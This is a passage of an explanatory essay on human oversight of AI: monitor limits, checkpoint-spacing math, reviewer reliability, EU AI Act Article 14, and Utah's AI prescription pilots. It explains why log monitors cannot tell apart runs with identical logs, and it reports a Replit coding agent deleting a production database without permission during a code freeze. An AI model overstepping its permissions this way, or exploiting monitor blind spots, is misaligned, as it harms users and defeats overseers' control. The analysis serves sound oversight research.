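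Moving a system to a new place can have the same effect. When Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other stations, a safeguard for unfamiliar data flagged every case and sent it to a person. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only assuming that reviewers never made mistakes and had unlimited time. Sometimes the check itself is faulty. Lean's kernel accepted a false proof in July 2026, and until the developers fixed the bug, a proof from a stranger needed checking beyond the kernel.

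Catalini and colleagues describe a slower way for tasks to drop out of the Safe Industrial Zone. In their model, people gain the experience to verify work partly by doing routine versions of it. If AI takes over the routine work and total practice falls by half, experience eventually halves too. By their formula, verification then costs twice as much at the same wage, so some tasks leave the zone even though the AI hasn't changed. They suggest replacing the lost practice with simulations. The loss of experience is a prediction from a simple model, not a measurement, but a hospital can easily watch for it by testing whether its newer nurses can still do triage unaided.

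A settled standard can become disputed too. A hospital may spend years aiming for the shortest average wait, and nobody objects until someone shows that this leaves a few patients waiting all night. The software is as accurate as before, but the people who set the goal now have to reconsider it and judge again whether the system works well. Whoever sorts a claim should therefore write down what the sorting depends on, such as "tier 2 as long as we follow up 300 patients a month", so that someone will notice when the follow-up stops.

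## Placing human checks and making them work

A hospital that follows up 300 triage patients a month has decided where to check its system and how often. That decision is harder for an AI agent that works alone through a hundred steps, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Such an agent needs checkpoints, where information or judgment from outside the system can correct it.

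### What a system's own record can't show

An agent usually keeps a log of everything it read, did and got back, and a second program can monitor the log for signs that the agent has strayed from its goal. Li and colleagues proved that if two possible runs would leave the same log, but the agent keeps to its goal in only one of them, the monitor can't be right about both. This is true however capable the monitor is, because it must give identical logs the same verdict.

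Their example is an invented reference in a bibliography. They cite an audit which found that in early 2026 about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist. Checking whether a work exists requires information from outside the paper, but it doesn't require a person. A program can look the work up in a database, while a professor who only reads the entry can't tell whether the work exists any better than the monitor can.

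They give a similar example in which a coding agent has to update a particular service that it can reach only through an alias. If the alias actually points to a different service that responds the same way, the agent's log will look perfect. A trustworthy identity check on the service would solve the problem, again without a person.

Human checks are harder to replace when the doubt is about the goal itself. If a user tells an agent to delete their old files, the log may be the same whether or not they meant to include the backups. The agent can ask the user or find an email explaining what they wanted, but either way the answer comes from the user.

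The proof applies only where two such runs are possible, which someone has to establish for each system. An imperfect monitor can also be useful. If invented references often have unusual page numbers, a program that flags such numbers will catch many of those references.

Li and colleagues also show that no algorithm can tell, for every possible agent, whether it will keep its goal forever. For any computer program, there could be an agent that simulates the program step by step and changes its goal if the program stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether such agents keep their goals could also predict whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s. Li and colleagues conclude that oversight has to continue while a system runs. This goes slightly further than the proof, because it may still be possible to prove that a particular agent will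 keep its goal. The more practical reason to check during a run is that agents make mistakes.

### How far apart checkpoints can be

Suppose each step of a task has a probability of at least $p$ of being correct, given that all the earlier steps were correct. Then the probability that $L$ steps in a row are all correct is at least $p^L$. The steps don't need to be independent, because $p$ is already conditional on the earlier steps being correct.

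Now suppose we want each stretch between checkpoints to be entirely correct with a probability of at least $\tau$, so that $p^L \geq \tau$. Taking logarithms gives $L \ln p \geq \ln \tau$. Since $\ln p$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the longest stretch allowed is

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With $\tau = 0.5$, checkpoints can be 13 steps apart if $p$ is 0.95, 68 steps apart if $p$ is 0.99, and 692 steps apart if $p$ is 0.999. Making errors ten times rarer therefore allows stretches about ten times as long.

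A target of 0.5 is lenient, since it allows half the stretches to contain a mistake. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$, the agent needs a checkpoint every two steps. Someone has to choose $\tau$ based on how much harm a mistake could do before the next checkpoint.

The rule also assumes $p$ is constant throughout the task. We can test this roughly with figures that Li and colleagues cite from METR. If errors are equally likely at every point, the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times the length it completes half the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. That is a fairly good match, but it comes from one old model, and METR's figures include runs where the agent recovered from its own mistakes.

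### Why counting checkpoints isn't enough

A checkpoint helps only if whoever is there finds the mistake and corrects it. Let $q$ be the probability that they do. A stretch is then correct after its checkpoint with a probability of at least $p^L + (1-p^L)q$, because either the agent got it right or the checkpoint fixed it. With $k$ checkpoints, the risk that at least one of them lets a mistake through is at most

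$$1 - \left[p^L + (1-p^L)\,q\right]^k.$$

A 100-step task with $p = 0.95$ and a checkpoint every 13 steps has eight checkpoints. The agent gets all 13 steps in a stretch right with probability $0.95^{13}$, or about 0.513. If $q$ is 0.99, the stretch is correct after its checkpoint with probability 0.513 + 0.487 × 0.99, or about 0.995. Raising that to the eighth power gives 0.962, so the risk of error is at most 3.8%.

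If $q$ is 0.6, the same calculation gives a risk of about 82%. A $q$ of 0.6 isn't especially pessimistic, because the specialists who checked AI research reports judged only 61% of the hidden test claims correctly. A company that advertises eight human checkpoints therefore tells us very little about its risk unless it has also measured $q$, for example by planting mistakes and counting how many its reviewers fix.

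Adding checkpoints doesn't make up for weak ones. This table applies the formula to other schedules for the same task:

| Chance that a checkpoint fixes a mistake | Check every 13 steps | Check every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 39% | 9.9% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 87% | 40% |

The formula doesn't show that one check at the end is best, because it uses the same $q$ for every schedule, as if a reviewer could sort out 100 steps of accumulated mistakes as easily as one wrong step. Li and colleagues also warn that these figures are upper limits on different things. With several checkpoints, the formula counts any mistake that gets past one of them, even if a later checkpoint fixes it.

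The formula also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct work. If they introduced errors into 5% of the correct stretches, the risk with $q = 0.99$ would rise from 3.8% to 22%. The formula doesn't account for a reviewer who gets tired by the eighth checkpoint either, although an organization could measure $q$ separately for late checkpoints.

An irreversible step needs a check before it happens, wherever it falls in the review schedule. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent made by the company Replit that deleted a production database without permission during a period when no changes were allowed. A reviewer at the next scheduled checkpoint could have noticed the deletion but not prevented it. Where events move too fast for people to check, the safeguard has to be automatic.

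### What the law asks of human overseers

Some checkpoints exist because the rules require a person to answer for the decision, as in the last of Li and colleagues' five tiers. The best-known legal duty of human oversight is *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

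The article requires people to approve individual decisions only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

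*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that human oversight is meant for risks that persist despite the act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity. These may well be the hardest risks for a person to spot. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but it sets no minimum for how many of the system's mistakes they must catch. A company could provide a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without knowing its $q$.

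Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The policies assume that people can do this effectively, but he found that the evidence suggests they can't. He argues that the requirement can even do harm, because it reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. He thinks agencies should show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and submit that evidence to public review.

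Green's survey compared what 41 policies required with research on how people perform, so it doesn't show that all of them failed. But it is easy to see how such policies could fail. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his remark that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

### Blame without control

Citing 2019 work by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, Li and colleagues warn that overseers without enough evidence, time and power risk becoming what she calls "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

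Suppose a clerk has to approve 300 benefit decisions in a 7.5-hour day, or one every 90 seconds, and sees the algorithm's recommendation but not the applicant's file. If the algorithm wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, the clerk's name is on the decision, although nobody could have found the mistake from what was on the screen. The clerk's approval doesn't make the decision more accurate, and it hides who was responsible for it.

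A signature means that someone answers for the decision only if the person signing can refuse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, in which software can record a rejection and continue anyway, from a gate, which changes what the software does next. An organization can test which one it has by having a reviewer reject something and checking whether the system stops. Jarmak would also assign responsibility only to people who have control, which in the clerk's case points to whoever chose the algorithm and set the pace of work.

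### Utah's schedule for withdrawing doctors

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions, as reported by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Doctors check less and less of its work as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's schedule:

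| Stage | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case afterward, at least once a week | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | One physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not set |

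To move to the next stage, the company has to meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state.

This is better than most oversight arrangements in one respect, because it ties the withdrawal of human checks to results. The Utah Department of Commerce's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars its terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm the AI causes. So a physician who samples one prescription in ten shouldn't end up taking the blame for errors in the other nine.

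Meeting the targets is only limited evidence. If physicians would agree with the AI only 90% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% on 100 prescriptions. The target also counts all disagreements equally, though giving five patients a cream when a slightly milder one would have worked matters less than giving one patient a drug they should never have had. Before the first stage ends, the state should see every disagreement, sorted by how much harm it could have done.

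The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence of how the AI would do alone, because two physicians have already filtered its prescriptions. The second stage provides better evidence because the AI's prescriptions go straight to patients. Even so, 500 patients without a serious event would only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, but probably not for heart drugs.

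Having two independent physicians in the first stage lets the state estimate how many mistakes both missed. Suppose the first objects to four prescriptions and the second to three, and two of these are the same. The first physician then caught two of the three problems the second found. If the first catches two thirds of all problems, the four they caught imply a total of about six. Together the physicians found five, so one faulty prescription probably got through. With such small numbers this estimate is rough, and it will be too low if the physicians tend to miss the same things.

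The AI and the physicians will miss the same things if the patient's record leaves them out. Patients fill out a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. If a patient forgets to mention another medicine, their record may look the same as that of someone who doesn't take it. An AI and two physicians who read only that record could all agree and be wrong. Pharmacy records or a phone call to the patient could supply the missing information, and the state could require one or the other for a sample of patients before it lets the AI prescribe alone.

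The timing of the checks also matters, because acne treatments often take two or three months to work. The four-week minimum would allow the pilot to leave its first stage before anyone knows whether the first patients got better. That stage can show that the AI prescribes as physicians would. Before the pilot enters its third stage, the company should also have to follow up with earlier patients and report how many improved, how many had side effects, and how many turned out to have something other than acne.

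Critics object to reducing review in stages. Writing about an earlier Utah pilot, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous." That is a real loss when each case could do serious harm. But a physician who has to review every case may review them badly. With 20 hours a month for 1,000 prescriptions, a physician has 72 seconds for each, compared with 12 minutes each for a random sample of 100. Reviewing the sample may show more about how well the AI is doing, but it doesn't protect a patient whose faulty prescription isn't in it. If 1% of prescriptions were faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 37% of the time, so the state should judge the third stage on several months of samples together.

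The earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. Spread evenly over 192 drugs, 250 patients would be only one or two per drug. Jarmak recommends giving coding agents more authority for one type of action at a time, without counting success at one type as evidence about another. Under the same principle, Utah would count reviewed patients separately for each group of similar drugs. The count should probably also restart when a company replaces the underlying AI model, since the old results came from a different system.

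Someone also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, which has been contentious in Utah. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only later. The board urged the state to suspend the pilot and argued that the board itself was best placed to assess it, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each such agreement is "a controlled test to assess safety and governance practices". Hooper Lundy adds that the incidents reported up to then posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients.

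The board's argument is about evidence, since its physicians probably know better than other officials which mistakes are dangerous. The state's AI office has the power to grant these exemptions but must consult the relevant agencies. It could ask the board to set the safety targets before a pilot begins and still make the final decision itself. Setting the targets in advance would also make it harder to relax them later for a company that narrowly missed them.
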